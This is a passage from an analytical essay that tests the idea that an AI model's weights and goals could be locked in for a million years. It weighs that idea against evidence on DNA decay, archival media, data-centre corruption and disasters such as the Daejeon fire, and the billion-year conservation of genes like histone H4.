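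Greenland is also a favourable case, so judging how long DNA lasts by samples from there would be survivorship bias. *Ancient DNA preservation in the Caribbean* estimates that DNA in Caribbean bones decays about 14 times faster than in Greenland and Alaska. Even in the slowest-decaying Caribbean sample, more than 99.9% of fragments would be too short to identify after 5,300 years. Warmth alone does not determine how long DNA lasts, however. *Scientists show that DNA can last for up to 50,000 years* (Killgrove, 2026) reports that researchers have recovered DNA up to 50,000 years old from animals in South Africa.

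Engineers can protect synthetic DNA better than bone does. Unprotected, it has a half-life of months to a few years in ordinary conditions, mostly because water breaks the chain, according to *Emerging Approaches to DNA Data Storage*. To keep water out, chemists wrote 83 kilobytes of data, with an error-correcting code, into 4,991 short strands and sealed them inside particles of silica, the main ingredient of glass. They recovered all the data after a week at 70 °C. *DNA storage*, a review of the field, reports that they extrapolated lifetimes of 2,000 years at 9.4 °C and two million years at −18 °C from heating tests.

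Packing in more DNA can greatly reduce that durability. Another review called *DNA storage*, about medical records, cites a denser version, 7.8% DNA by weight, with a half-life of only 20 to 90 years at 20 °C. DNA's long lifetimes depend on cold, which is a disadvantage compared with glass. A naturally frozen place such as northern Greenland can keep DNA cold without staff for as long as the climate allows, while a warehouse freezer needs power.

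### Marks without a reader

Old records that still survive provide evidence beyond the predictions of ageing tests. De Vries and colleagues cite an estimate that a painting in the El Castillo cave in Spain, still visible on the rock, is more than 40,000 years old. This shows that pigment in a sheltered place can last that long without maintenance, but a single example doesn't show how often it does.

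Digital records can become unreadable much sooner. In 1986 the BBC marked the 900th anniversary of the Domesday Book, the English land survey of 1086, with a new survey to which over a million people contributed. It put the results on laser discs that needed a particular computer and a specialised player. *A tape I cannot read*, an essay by a former Bell Labs employee, recounts that by 2002 the equipment was so rare that hardly anyone could use the discs, and specialists spent years rescuing the contents. The parchment of 1086 was still perfectly readable. (Parchment had the advantage of archivists looking after it, but reading it took no machine.)

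The essay's title refers to the author's cartridge of files from the 1990s. The author has never had a drive that could read it, and even with one would have to work out which program had packed the files and in what format. Reading digital data requires the right device, knowledge of the disk or tape's layout and of the file format, and software that can open that format. Losing any one of these can make the rest useless. In the 1990s, NASA moved pictures from its Viking missions to Mars off cracking tapes and onto CDs, but nobody maintained the software for viewing them. Recovering 3,000 of the 56,000 images took two years.

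A tape at the University of Utah fared better. In July 2025, staff found a reel in a storage room whose label suggested it held the fourth edition of Unix, an operating system Bell Labs released in November 1973. Until then, according to *An initial analysis of the discovered Unix V4 tape* (2025), people thought only the manual had survived. The university had long since got rid of its tape readers, so its researchers took the reel to the Computer History Museum in California.

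There the curator Al Kossow used a modified drive to record the raw magnetic signal, then used software to decode it into bits. In SIGGRAPH's *UNIX V4 and the Utah Teapot*, one of the Utah team says that 1.1 gigabytes of signal yielded 2.4 megabytes of data, and that the tape was in immaculate condition. The system now runs in an emulator, a program that imitates the old computer. De Vries and colleagues expect magnetic tape to last several decades in good storage, and this tape kept its data for 52 years without anyone copying it. But the recovery in December 2025 also depended on a curator who knew 1970s tape formats, and on hobbyists and historians who had spent decades restoring other versions of Unix.

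A designer who expects no such help can make the marks legible without special equipment. The Long Now Foundation made a nickel disc with 13,000 pages of information on more than 1,500 languages. The pages are tiny images of text, so a reader needs a microscope and must know one of the languages. The disc scratches easily, so it needs a case.

de Vries and colleagues propose combining large and small marks. A finder could read the large ones by eye or with an ordinary microscope, and these could include plans for building a machine to read the small ones. Storing the machine itself would not help, they argue, because it would have to last as long as the disc. Their own prototype showed how easily reading can fail first. It carried a pattern of QR codes, the square barcodes that phones can scan, and after heating, many would no longer scan although the tungsten was still there. Cracks in the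 covering had changed the colours and confused the software. When the researchers repaired the corner markers in an image of one damaged code by hand, it scanned again.

Project Silica gives up that kind of legibility to gain capacity. Someone looking at a plate under a microscope would see layers of faint spots. To read them, they would need to know how brightness maps to symbols and which error-correcting code the writers used.

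### A model in a vault

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so it would just fit on one borosilicate plate. If the plate stayed dry and unbroken, the weights could plausibly outlast every institution that exists today. Running the model would also require a suitable computer, a description of which calculations to do with the weights and in what order, and a table for turning text into numbers and back. The description and table are tiny compared with the weights, so the makers could engrave them in plain words, as de Vries and colleagues suggest for their reading machine. Someone who found the plate and had roughly today's technology could then build whatever else was needed to run the model.

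A stored model enforces nothing until somebody runs it. Its disposition to serve a regime may be intact in the weights, but whether it ever acts on that disposition depends on the motives of the people who find it. They may have no use for the regime, or may retrain the model to serve themselves. People who inherit a record may also put their own needs ahead of preserving it. NASA can no longer find the original recordings of the television signal from the Apollo 11 moonwalk, and the most likely explanation, according to *A tape I cannot read*, is that it erased and reused the tapes during a shortage.

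A plate in a vault would be more useful to an institution that was still running. A laser writes the glass and a separate microscope reads it, so an intruder who had corrupted every online copy of the weights could not alter the plate over a network. Staff could restore the original from the plate if they had also kept a working reader and the software to decode its images.

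## How well do maintained archives keep their data?

Most of the data that people want to keep is stored in data centres, where staff replace worn-out disks and software checks for damage. An institution guarding an AI's goal would probably maintain its data the same way, so how well these archives have kept their data is directly relevant to the lock-in argument.

In *Bit Preservation*, Rosenthal (2010), an engineer at Stanford University Libraries, proposed a test for maintained archives. Colleagues had called the preservation of bits "a solved problem". Rosenthal replied that if the problem was solved, they should be able to keep a petabyte for a century with at least a 50% chance that every bit would survive. Rosenthal considered this a low bar, since petabyte collections worth keeping already existed.

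### A petabyte for a century

The test treats an archive as a black box. Bits go in, and years later bits come out, after whatever copying and repair has happened inside. Suppose that each bit behaves like a radioactive atom, with the same small chance of flipping every year, regardless of what the others do. If the bit half-life is $h$, the chance that all of $N$ bits are still unflipped after $t$ years is

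$$2^{-Nt/h}.$$

This equals one half when $h = Nt$. A petabyte is $8 \times 10^{15}$ bits, so keeping it for 100 years requires a bit half-life of $8 \times 10^{17}$ years, about 60 million times the age of the universe.

A terabyte of AI weights is $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. For a 50% chance of keeping them all unchanged for a million years, each bit needs a half-life of $8 \times 10^{18}$ years. That is ten times the half-life needed to keep a petabyte for a century, because there is a thousandth of the data but it has to last ten thousand times as long. A 99% chance requires a half-life about 69 times as long. These half-lives are for the whole system, including repairs, so the individual disks can be much less reliable. Finnveden's five copies with a daily vote would have a half-life of about $6 \times 10^{28}$ years if errors were independent.

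Checking that a real archive is this good is much harder than calculating how good it needs to be. Rosenthal's *Keeping Bits Safe* (2010) describes a test in which a buyer fills a thousand one-petabyte systems with data, waits a year, and reads everything back. If the systems are just good enough, about seven of the 8 quintillion bits will have flipped (Rosenthal's rougher estimate is five). Worse systems could have as few flips by luck, so a firm answer would take more data or more time. Even the one-year test would cost ten times as much as the system the buyer wanted.

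Cost alone need not stop an organisation that already holds 4.3 exabytes. If it found no flipped bit in a year, it would have fairly good evidence, at the usual 95% level, of a bit half-life above $8 \times 10^{18}$ years. But it would have tested only random flips. Watching many systems for a short time can replace watching one system for a long time only if the risks stay the same from year to year. Even a one-year test of a thousand archives would not show how they fare through a century of wars, budget cuts and software changes.

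Manufacturers nevertheless advertised very long lifetimes. Sun Microsystems gave one of its storage systems a mean time to data loss of 2.4 million years, while its terms of sale disclaimed liability for any loss. Ten machines could have that average even if three lost data in the first year, provided four lost it after 2.4 million years and three after 4.8 million. Observation could not have confirmed the figure either. If a manufacturer sold 200,000 such machines for $10 billion and watched each for ten years, it would collect two million machine-years of data, less than one average lifetime.

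Such figures come from simulations. Rosenthal examined a respected simulation of Pergamum, a storage design from the University of California, Santa Cruz, which gave a mean time to data loss of 1,400 years for 10 petabytes. The simulation assumed that disks fail independently and that the software has no bugs, and it left out operators' mistakes and attacks. Rosenthal therefore treats the loss rates from these models as minimums.

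### What CERN and NetApp measured

Researchers began publishing measurements from large working systems only in 2007. *Silent Corruptions* (Kelemen, 2007) describes a program at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, that wrote a known pattern of bits to storage, read it back and raised an alert if the two differed. Over six months, the program wrote about 97 petabytes to many kinds of storage, mostly RAID arrays, which are groups of disks with enough redundant data to rebuild a failed disk. About 192 megabytes came back wrong without the storage system reporting an error, which engineers call silent corruption. About two thirds of the corrupted data was still wrong when read again.

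Kelemen quotes a specified error rate of one bit in $10^{15}$ for high-quality disks. At that rate, 97 petabytes should contain fewer than a thousand wrong bits, so most of the damage probably came from other sources. Rosenthal cites research that found substantial errors in computers' memory and in the path between a program and the disk.

Rosenthal used CERN's results to calculate a bit half-life of at most about 200 million years. The petabyte test requires a half-life about four billion times as long, and keeping a terabyte unchanged for a million years requires one 40 billion times as long.

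The largest study of the period, *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* by Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, followed 1.53 million disk drives for 41 months. It used records from systems that the storage company NetApp had sold to customers. These systems regularly read every block of data and calculate its checksum, a short number that almost always changes if the data changes. If the result doesn't match the checksum stored with the block, the system rebuilds the block from the other disks.

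According to Rosenthal's account of the study, the drives had more than 400,000 incidents of silent corruption. The regular checks missed over 30,000 of these, which were found only when the system was rebuilding a failed disk. Because rebuilding depends on the data on the surviving disks, these incidents could have caused permanent loss, though the figures don't show how many did.

The measurements are nearly twenty years old, so they aren't a reliable guide to error rates in today's equipment. They also describe single stores rather than archives with several separate copies. If corruption in separate stores were independent, five stores as error-prone as CERN's, compared once a month, would have a half-life of about $10^{26}$ years and easily pass both tests.

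But the faults were not independent. Rosenthal notes that every study of actual failures had found significant correlations between them. Operators also cause losses, and their errors reportedly accounted for three quarters of all data-loss incidents at the San Diego Supercomputer Center over 20 years. This figure is weak evidence because it comes from a personal communication and counts incidents, not the amount of data lost. If it is roughly right, perfect hardware would have prevented at most about a quarter of the centre's incidents.

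### Copies, audits and votes

Archives respond by keeping several copies, making them as independent as they can, and auditing and repairing them. All three cost money. For example, calculating checksums for a petabyte once a month means continuously reading about three billion bits a second.

Keeping copies on independent systems is expensive. Identical systems are cheaper to buy and run, but they share bugs. Rosenthal cites several studies of storage software that found bugs capable of destroying data in every system they examined. Another study examined the methods RAID systems use to protect and repair data and found flaws in all of them.

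More durable media would still need maintenance. *Keeping Bits Safe* considers "stone" DVDs whose makers claimed a life of 1,000 years. A petabyte would fill 200,000 of them, and a lot could go wrong with that many discs in a century. Durability may also be worth little to an archive that replaces failed parts. In *Talk at FAST BoF* (Rosenthal, 2014), an executive of the storage company Backblaze describes 30,000 drives that cost $4 million. If 2% fail, replacing them takes one employee about a month. Halving the failure rate would save only about $5,000, so the executive advises buying cheap parts and designing for failure.

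Audits have to allow for false answers as well as damage. If an archive pays a company to store a file and occasionally asks for its checksum, the company could lose the file and still answer correctly by saving the number. *Keeping Bits Safe* recommends sending a new random string each time and asking for the checksum of the string and the file together. The company can't compute the answer in advance, so a correct reply shows that it still had access to the file when it received the string.

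Libraries use the same method in LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), the Stanford programme on which Rosenthal worked. Each participating library runs a machine that holds its own copy of the journals the library wants to preserve. From time to time, a machine polls a random sample of the other libraries' machines about one part of its collection. It sends them a random string, and each votes by returning a checksum of the string and its own copy.

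The machine that called the poll compares these replies with the checksum of its own copy. If nearly all match, the copy is probably sound. If nearly all differ, the machine treats its copy as damaged, fetches a replacement from another library and checks that the replacement matches the replies. If the replies are split, it changes nothing and alerts a person. Random damage rarely spoils many copies of the same article at once, so a split suggests an attack or a shared fault. The system also limits how often machines hold polls, which prevents an intruder from using the repair process to spread a bad copy quickly.

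The number of copies libraries need depends on how often individual copies disappear. One study of paper journals, which Rosenthal cites, found that libraries needed between 3 and 31 copies to keep the chance of loss over a century between one in a thousand and one in a million. Paper lasts longer than a disk but is harder to repair, so these figures do not apply directly to digital archives.

### The Daejeon fire

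On 26 September 2025, a fire started in a server room at South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon. It stopped all 709 government systems there, and restoring them took 95 days. The fire also destroyed G-Drive, the online storage where officials kept their working files. The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reports that G-Drive had 125,000 active users and that 858 terabytes were lost.

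An interior ministry official explained that G-Drive was "large-capacity, low-performance storage" and, unlike other systems, had no backup. According to the official account, final reports probably survived because documents sent for approval went into another system. The Ministry of Personnel Management was badly affected because it reportedly kept all its work on G-Drive and none on staff computers.

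State auditors reported on the fire a year later. According to a Korean newspaper article on their findings, *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”* (김, 2026), the data centre had left G-Drive out of its backups because the drive's contents were bulky and unstructured. It had also left out a large fire service dataset, which was lost too. For 237 of the 709 systems, the backup was in the same server room as the original. Only 54 had a disaster-recovery system, and staff managed to use only seven of those.

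According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), the fire began while workers were moving lithium batteries away from the servers and into the basement, a precaution managers chose after a battery fire at another Korean data centre in 2022. The contractors had passed the work down to two firms that were not registered to do electrical work. The workers cut the power to only one of eight battery racks, and sparks flew between two racks. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) adds that the centre had earlier refused a fire-safety inspection because the server rooms were a security zone. During the fire, it asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment.

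A simulation of disk failures would not have included any of this, especially a security rule that made the data less safe by keeping inspectors out.

Money was part of the explanation. Financial News' *Backup Activation Delayed Due to Budget Shortage* (2025), an editorial published three days after the fire, blamed a lack of funds. But another copy of G-Drive would have cost far less than the damage. In 2008 the San Diego centre spent about $420,000 a year to keep a petabyte on tape, and at that price G-Drive's 858 terabytes would have cost about $360,000 a year. The auditors put the total cost of the fire, including the disruption to the public, at 351.1 billion won, or about $260 million.

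Duplicating a running service costs much more than copying its data. The government's recovery plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), provides for 134 new disaster-recovery systems in 2026. Thirteen would run in parallel with the originals, at a cost of 212 billion won. The other 121 would copy the stored data for use on other servers, at a cost of 94 billion won. On average, a parallel system costs about 20 times as much as a stored copy. The plan records that in 2024 one agency asked for a disaster-recovery system for a top-priority service, and that the data centre told it to wait until officials settled a general policy.

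### When the money stops

A digital archive can also lose everything if its funding stops. Rosenthal and colleagues (2012) observe in *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* that paper survives neglect well, whereas bits need "a continual flow of money". Extra copies and audits reduce the risk of damage, but they cost money and so make the archive more likely to run out of funds.

For decades, falling prices made this seem a minor problem. If the cost of storage falls by a fraction $k$ every year, then keeping data forever costs

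$$1 + (1-k) + (1-k)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{k}$$

times the first year's bill, even if the money earns no interest. At the 30% a year that the British Library assumed, 3.3 years' costs would pay for storage forever. In 2010 Princeton University offered to store data permanently for a single payment of twice the initial cost.

If storage prices fall by only 10% a year, the sum needed to store data indefinitely rises to ten times the first year's cost, and if prices stop falling, no finite sum is enough without interest. In a 2014 talk, Rosenthal described the effect of the 2011 floods in Thailand, which destroyed 40% of the world's capacity to make disks. The price per byte almost doubled, and more than two years later it was still far higher than it would have been without the floods. Every archive that needed new disks faced the same increase, however far apart it kept its copies. Prices can't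 keep falling at these rates for a million years, so an archive would need an income for as long as it existed.

### What a rich institution could buy

An advocate of the lock-in argument can reply that these archives were short of money and staff, and that a worldwide institution run by AI would not be. This is a good reply for a file as small as an AI's weights. The weights of a finished model do not grow, unlike the collections Rosenthal worried about, which grew faster than budgets. At San Diego's 2008 prices, keeping a terabyte on disk cost about $1,050 a year, so a thousand one-terabyte copies would cost about $1 million a year. A machine could read each copy over an ordinary gigabit connection in a little over two hours and check it every day.

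That would be enough to deal with random corruption, and such an institution would not need to save money by leaving a crucial file without a backup. It could also afford to use several designs of hardware and software, maintain distant sites and rehearse recovery regularly. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned company, tests its recovery system by cutting the power to its own headquarters without warning. Similar tests at Daejeon might have revealed how few of its recovery systems were usable.

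Automation would prevent some human errors, such as dismantling a battery rack with the power on. But human operators at different archives usually make their mistakes separately. If copies of one AI model ran every site, a flaw in its judgement could cause the same mistake everywhere at once. The institution could pay for several different models, but some of them might disagree with the one whose goal it wanted to preserve.

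Money protects data less well against attack, because attackers choose their targets. According to a Korean news report, *드론 한대에 도시 멈췄다…전쟁 표적 된 데이터센터* (윤, 2026), a Ukrainian drone hit a data centre in Russia belonging to the technology company Yandex on 11 October 2026 and destroyed thousands of servers at once. The attack came within days of strikes at Sasovo and Kaluga. Yandex may have had other copies of its data, but in a war the loss of one site can make the loss of the next more likely. More sites and offline copies would help, though a rich enemy can also afford more drones. The lock-in argument's assumption that the institution has no serious rival removes much of this difficulty.

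An institution that wanted to correct its model would still have to give some insider the authority to change every copy. Requiring several people or systems to approve each change would make abuse harder, but they could still collude or all approve the same mistake.

Even a wealthy institution might stop funding its archive. The archive is supposed to preserve the institution's goal, but its budget depends on decision-makers who still care about that goal. If their motivations changed, they could stop paying for the copies or replace them with a version they preferred.

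The libraries' independence may be the hardest part of LOCKSS to reproduce. Each library owns its copy, and no director can order all the others to change theirs. A worldwide institution under a single command would have to give up control of some copies to get the same protection. It would probably also want to keep the weights secret, and each independent holder would increase the risk of theft.

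## How have some genes changed so little in a billion years?

Living cells also constantly maintain their records, some of which are far older than anything people have made. Cells store these records in DNA, which has four bases, called A, C, G and T. In a cell, two strands of DNA wind around each other, with A always facing T and C always facing G, so either strand can be used to rebuild the other.

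Most genes are stretches of DNA that specify a protein, a chain of amino acids that does some job in the cell, such as digesting a sugar. The cell copies the gene into RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, and reads the copy three bases at a time. Each triplet stands for one of 20 amino acids or for "stop".

DNA does not last well without repair, even in a living cell. Tomas Lindahl, who shared the 2015 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, told Xie and Jiao (2019), in *That’s A Scientist Should Do*, that DNA's instability was unexpected when it was discovered, and implied that cells must have some way to repair DNA. Chemicals and radiation damage DNA repeatedly, according to W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *DNA Replication, Repair, and Recombination*. When only one strand is damaged, enzymes can cut out the damaged piece and rebuild it from the other strand.

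### Three safeguards on one copied base

Before a cell divides, it separates the two strands of its DNA and builds a new matching strand for each. Suppose the copying machinery reaches a G, whose correct partner is C, but a T arrives instead.

*Eukaryotic Mismatch Repair in Relation to DNA Replication* (Kunkel and Erie, 2015) estimates that if bases paired only according to how well they stuck together, about one in every 100 to 1,000 would be wrong. DNA polymerase, the enzyme that builds the new strand, makes far fewer errors because it has to close tightly around each new pair before it can attach the base, and it does this more easily when the pair has the right shape. A T opposite a G has the wrong shape, so it usually drifts away. This process, called base selection, lets through about one wrong base in 100,000.

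If the T is attached anyway, the polymerase has trouble adding the next base because the end of the new strand is not properly paired. The loose end slips into another part of the enzyme, which cuts off the T, and copying resumes. About one error in 100 escapes this proofreading. Yeast has two main polymerases, and *How asymmetric DNA replication achieves symmetrical fidelity* (2021) reports that one also removes errors made by the other.

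Mismatch repair corrects most of the remaining errors. Certain proteins recognise the badly fitting pair, but they must also identify whether the G or the T is the mistake. In the bacterium *E. coli*, the new strand briefly lacks the chemical tags found on the old one. The proteins cut a section out of the untagged strand, and a polymerase fills the gap by copying from the old strand. Human cells distinguish the strands differently, probably by breaks in the new one. About one error in 1,000 escapes repair.

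Multiplying these three rates from W. W. Norton shows the effect of each step. A human cell has about 6.2 billion base pairs, counting both parents' sets.

| After this step | Errors per base copied | Errors in each new cell |
|---|---|---|
| Base selection | 1 in 100,000 | 62,000 |
| Proofreading | 1 in 10 million | 620 |
| Mismatch repair | 1 in 10 billion | 0.6 |

The figures are rounded and vary with the type of error and the organism. Kunkel and Erie put the average success rate of mismatch repair at 99%, with a range from almost nothing to more than 99.999%. Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk (2018), in *Fidelity of DNA replication*, estimate that proofreading improves accuracy 100-fold to 1,000-fold and that the final error rate is between one in 100 million and one in 10 billion.

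All three safeguards depend on the old strand, and they have little time to use it. Once *E. coli* has tagged the new strand as well, the repair proteins can't distinguish the original base from the error, and they may replace the G. If they do nothing, the next round of copying pairs the T with an A. The result is a normal T–A pair where there should be a C–G pair, and nothing in the cell can detect the error. The double error in Hamming's block also became undetectable, because every check passed afterwards.

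### Seventy new mutations in every child

Researchers can count the errors that get through by comparing the DNA of parents and children. In *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference* (2025), Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues sequenced 28 members of one family with five different technologies, so that they would not mistake one machine's error for a mutation. They found about 74.5 new single-base changes per child, and between 98 and 206 changes in total when they included other kinds, such as repeated sequences that grow or shrink. The parents' egg and sperm cells contributed 1.17 changes per 100 million bases per generation, most of them from the father. Each extra year of the father's age added about 1.5 small mutations.

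This agrees well with the copying error rate in *E. coli*, which is about three errors per 10 billion bases. W. W. Norton's *The Maintenance of DNA Sequences* estimates that about 100 cell divisions separate a fertilised egg from the eggs or sperm of the next generation. One change per 100 million bases, spread over 100 divisions, is one per 10 billion bases copied.

### What accurate copying cannot do

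Even at an error rate of one in 10 billion, copying DNA for a billion years introduces many errors. DNA whose exact sequence makes no difference to the organism shows how much copying alone would preserve. Biologists call mutations in such DNA neutral.

A population of $N$ individuals carries $2N$ copies of each gene, one from each parent. If each copy mutates with probability $\mu$ per generation, $2N\mu$ new mutations appear. Most die out by chance, because their carriers happen to leave no descendants or pass on the other copy. A neutral mutation has a $1/2N$ chance of being the one that eventually spreads to everybody, so the rate at which the whole population changes is

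$$2N\mu \times \frac{1}{2N} = \mu.$$

Neutral DNA changes at the mutation rate however many individuals carry copies of it, because population size cancels out when the rate is calculated. Extra copies therefore don't slow the change if they aren't compared and repaired.

The yearly rate depends on the species. *The Effect of Age and Sex on the Rate of Germline Mutations*, a study of 33 sets of barn owl parents and offspring, found 4.96 changes per billion bases per generation. The parents were 2.73 years old on average, which makes 1.82 per billion per year. Take a round figure of $2 \times 10^{-9}$ and apply it to a stretch of 300 bases for a billion years. Each base changes twice on average, so the whole stretch undergoes about 600 changes. The chance that it undergoes none is

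$$e^{-600} \approx 10^{-261}.$$

Some bases will change and later change back. If every kind of change is equally likely, the fraction that match the original at the end is

$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}e^{-8/3} \approx 0.30,$$

or about 91 bases out of 300. A random sequence would match at 75, because there are only four bases to choose from. Two separate descendants of the stretch would match each other at about 76, and nobody comparing them could tell that they had a common origin.

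Humans mutate more slowly per year because their generations are longer. If parents are about 29 years old, Porubsky and colleagues' figure works out to $4 \times 10^{-10}$ mutations per base per year, which raises the chance of no change to $e^{-120}$, or about $10^{-52}$. For a 50% chance of keeping all 300 bases, the rate would have to be nearly 900 times lower than the owls'. At the owls' rate, a base has a half-life of about 350 million years, not much better than the 200 million years that Rosenthal calculated for a bit in CERN's storage.

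### Repair without an original

Purifying selection protects some genes for much longer. It removes harmful mutations because their carriers leave fewer descendants. If a mutation ruins a protein that an embryo needs, the embryo dies without passing the mutation on. Milder mutations last for some generations, but they become rarer as carriers of other versions of the gene leave more descendants.

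Even a tiny disadvantage is enough. Suppose each copy of a mutation reduces its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction $d$, and write $S = 4Nd$. Compared with a neutral mutation, its chance of spreading to the whole population is about

$$\frac{S}{e^{S}-1}.$$

In a breeding population of 10,000, a mutation that reduces its carriers' offspring by one in a thousand has $S = 40$, and its chance of spreading through the whole population is about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ of a neutral mutation's. A laboratory would probably not notice such a small reduction. If the reduction is only one in 100,000, then $S = 0.4$ and the chance is 81% of a neutral mutation's, so selection hardly protects the gene. In small populations, slightly harmful changes can accumulate.

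Whether a version of a gene lasts depends largely on how well the organisms carrying it survive and reproduce compared with others. Cells keep no master copy to check their genes against, so selection won't remove a changed gene that works just as well as the old one, even if its sequence is quite different.

Histones, the proteins that DNA winds around, have changed much less than the genes that encode them. There are 64 DNA triplets and only 20 amino acids, so several triplets usually stand for the same amino acid, and many changes to a gene leave its protein unchanged. *The evolutionary differentiation of two histone H2A.Z variants in chordates* compared three versions of one histone. The genes had diverged by 0.67 to 0.69 changes per site at positions where a change doesn't affect the protein, while the proteins had diverged by only 0.03 to 0.05 changes per amino acid. If selection had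 protected the DNA sequence itself, both figures would have been low.

Biologists use the same reasoning to find the protected parts of a genome, by looking for places that have changed less than expected. *Distribution and intensity of constraint in mammalian genomic sequence* (2005) compared 1.9 million bases of human DNA with matching stretches from 28 other mammals. A neutral base would have changed about 3.9 times across all the branches of the family tree combined. About 5.5% of the human stretch had changed significantly less than that, and around 150,000 expected changes were missing. The researchers shuffled the data to see how often this pattern would arise by chance, and set their threshold so that about 95% of the bases they identified should be truly protected. Selection also makes such DNA less likely to be lost entirely. *Dispensability of mammalian DNA* (2008) found that rodents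 were over 300 times less likely to have lost the most strongly conserved stretches than neutral ones.

Selection can remove the harmful errors that remain only because the enzymes keep errors rare. If every child had several seriously harmful new mutations, no undamaged copies would exist to out-reproduce the damaged ones. W. W. Norton suggests that the present mutation rate limits an organism to perhaps 30,000 essential genes, and that a rate ten times higher would limit it to about 3,000, fewer than a fruit fly needs.

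### Histone H4

Histone H4 is the most famous case of a protein that has barely changed. In plants and animals, about 146 base pairs of DNA wrap around a core of eight histones, two of which are H4, and a human cell has some 30 million of these spools. Nearly all of H4's surface touches either the DNA or another histone, so a change almost anywhere would make a difference.

In the 1960s, biochemists sorted the histones of pea plants and of calf thymus, a gland rich in DNA, into their different kinds. In *Studies on Plant and Animal Histones*, Fambrough (1968) proposed that the two sets had a common ancestry and did the same job. A year later, Fambrough and three colleagues published the complete sequence of one pea histone, H4. The protein database BIOPEP-UWM still lists the sequence in its entry *Histone H4, garden pea (Pisum sativum)*. Pea H4 has 102 amino acids, and calf H4 differs at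 only two of them. The pea has isoleucine where the calf has valine at position 60, and arginine where the calf has lysine at position 77. The amino acids in each pair are chemically similar.

The last common ancestor of peas and cows was a single-celled organism that lived roughly 1.5 billion years ago, although estimates differ by a few hundred million years. The two lineages have therefore evolved separately for a combined total of about three billion years. At the neutral rate used above, a gene of this length (306 bases) would have undergone about 1,400 amino acid changes in that time. The pea and cow versions of H4 have two visible differences, so H4 has changed about 700 times more slowly than the neutral rate.

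However, comparing peas with cows makes histone H4 look more stable than some other comparisons do. Baker's yeast is more closely related to cows than peas are, but its H4 differs from the cow's at eight of 102 positions. H4 is also famous because it is one of the slowest-changing proteins known, so it shows how strong purifying selection can be, not how well genes usually last. Still, eight differences is remarkably few, and H4 has stayed nearly the same in a great many species whose lineages separated long ago, which makes it much better evidence than a single case that could be due to luck.

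### The core of the ribosome

An older case is the ribosome, the machine that reads RNA and assembles proteins. Every known cell has ribosomes, which consist of RNA and proteins. Bacterial and yeast ribosomes differ in size and in their outer parts, but they share a core of about 4,400 RNA bases and 34 proteins, folded in nearly the same way. Many of the bases in this core have changed, often in pairs that still fit together, so its structure has lasted better than its sequence.

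In a few places the sequence itself has hardly changed. One loop in the larger half of the ribosome contains a run of 12 bases, AGUACGAGAGGA, that is the same in bacteria, yeast and humans. (RNA uses U where DNA has T.) The loop helps power each step of protein-building. Ricin, the poison in castor beans, removes one base from this loop, which stops the ribosome from building proteins.

The last common ancestor of all present life, estimated to have lived about 3.5 to 4.2 billion years ago, already had this core. At the neutral rate used above, a run of 12 bases would have about a $10^{-42}$ chance of staying unchanged for four billion years in a single line of descent.

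### The genetic code

The genetic code, the table that matches triplets of bases to amino acids, is as old as the ribosome's core. It is a different sort of record from a gene, because cells use it to read all their genes. In the terms used earlier, a gene's bases are symbols, and the code is part of what gives them meaning.

Two kinds of molecule together determine the table, which is not stored in any one place in the cell. Transfer RNAs each recognise certain triplets at one end and carry an amino acid at the other, and enzymes load the right amino acid onto each transfer RNA. A mutation affecting one of these molecules could easily make a cell read a triplet differently, yet the code has stayed almost the same.

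The biologist Francis Crick gave the standard answer in 1968, in *The Origin of the Genetic Code*. A mutation in a gene usually affects one protein, but a mutation that changes which amino acid a triplet stands for affects every protein whose gene contains that triplet, which may be thousands. Some of those proteins would probably stop working, and the cell would die unless many other mutations happened to correct them all at the same time. Early cells may have had few enough proteins to tolerate changes to the code, but once they had many, the code could no longer change. Crick called this the "frozen accident" theory because, in its extreme form, it proposes that triplets were originally paired with amino acids by chance.

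The evidence for the "accident" half of the theory is weaker than for the "frozen" half. Triplets that differ by one base often code for the same or similar amino acids, which limits the harm a single error can do. Researchers generated random codes by computer and found that only about one in a million limited this harm better. This suggests that selection shaped the code before it froze.

The code has also changed slightly. In 1979, biologists discovered that human mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food and have a little DNA of their own, use a slightly different table. Four of the 64 triplets have different meanings, including UGA, which normally means "stop" but in mitochondria means the amino acid tryptophan. Biologists have since catalogued more than two dozen variants, most of them in mitochondria and the rest in certain bacteria, yeasts and single-celled creatures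 called ciliates. Each variant changes only a few triplets, and many of the changes involve "stop".

These exceptions mostly fit Crick's argument. Human mitochondrial DNA specifies just 13 proteins, so a change to its code can damage only a few proteins. A "stop" triplet occurs only once per gene, at the end, so giving it a new meaning usually makes some proteins too long but leaves the rest of their sequence unchanged. Some yeasts are harder to explain because they read CUG, which normally means leucine, as serine. The triplet may have first become very rare in their genes, which would have made the change less harmful.

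In 2019, researchers in Cambridge, England, tested the argument more directly by building a version of *E. coli* without two of the triplets for serine and one of those for "stop". They replaced 18,214 triplets across the genome with others of the same meaning. The bacteria survived, though they grew more slowly, and the team later assigned new meanings to the triplets it had freed. So chemistry does not fix the code. The code lasts because changing it means altering thousands of places together, which natural mutation almost never does, although researchers who control the whole genome can.

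### Old messages in short-lived carriers

All of these records have been copied an enormous number of times. A line of cells that divides once a day copies its DNA 365 billion times in a billion years. Individual DNA molecules last a very short time by comparison. In a moa bone, hardly any 50-base stretches of DNA would still be intact after 100,000 years, whereas H4 has kept nearly all of its sequence for about 15,000 times as long.

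As in digital storage, discrete symbols make this possible, because each position in H4 holds one of 20 amino acids and nothing in between. Discrete information can persist for more than a billion years in carriers that each last only hours or decades, which is a clear precedent, for the medium and the symbols, for the million-year spans in the lock-in argument. The information in H4 lasted because organisms that inherited a damaged copy died or left fewer young.

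## Does natural selection preserve any message, or only useful ones?

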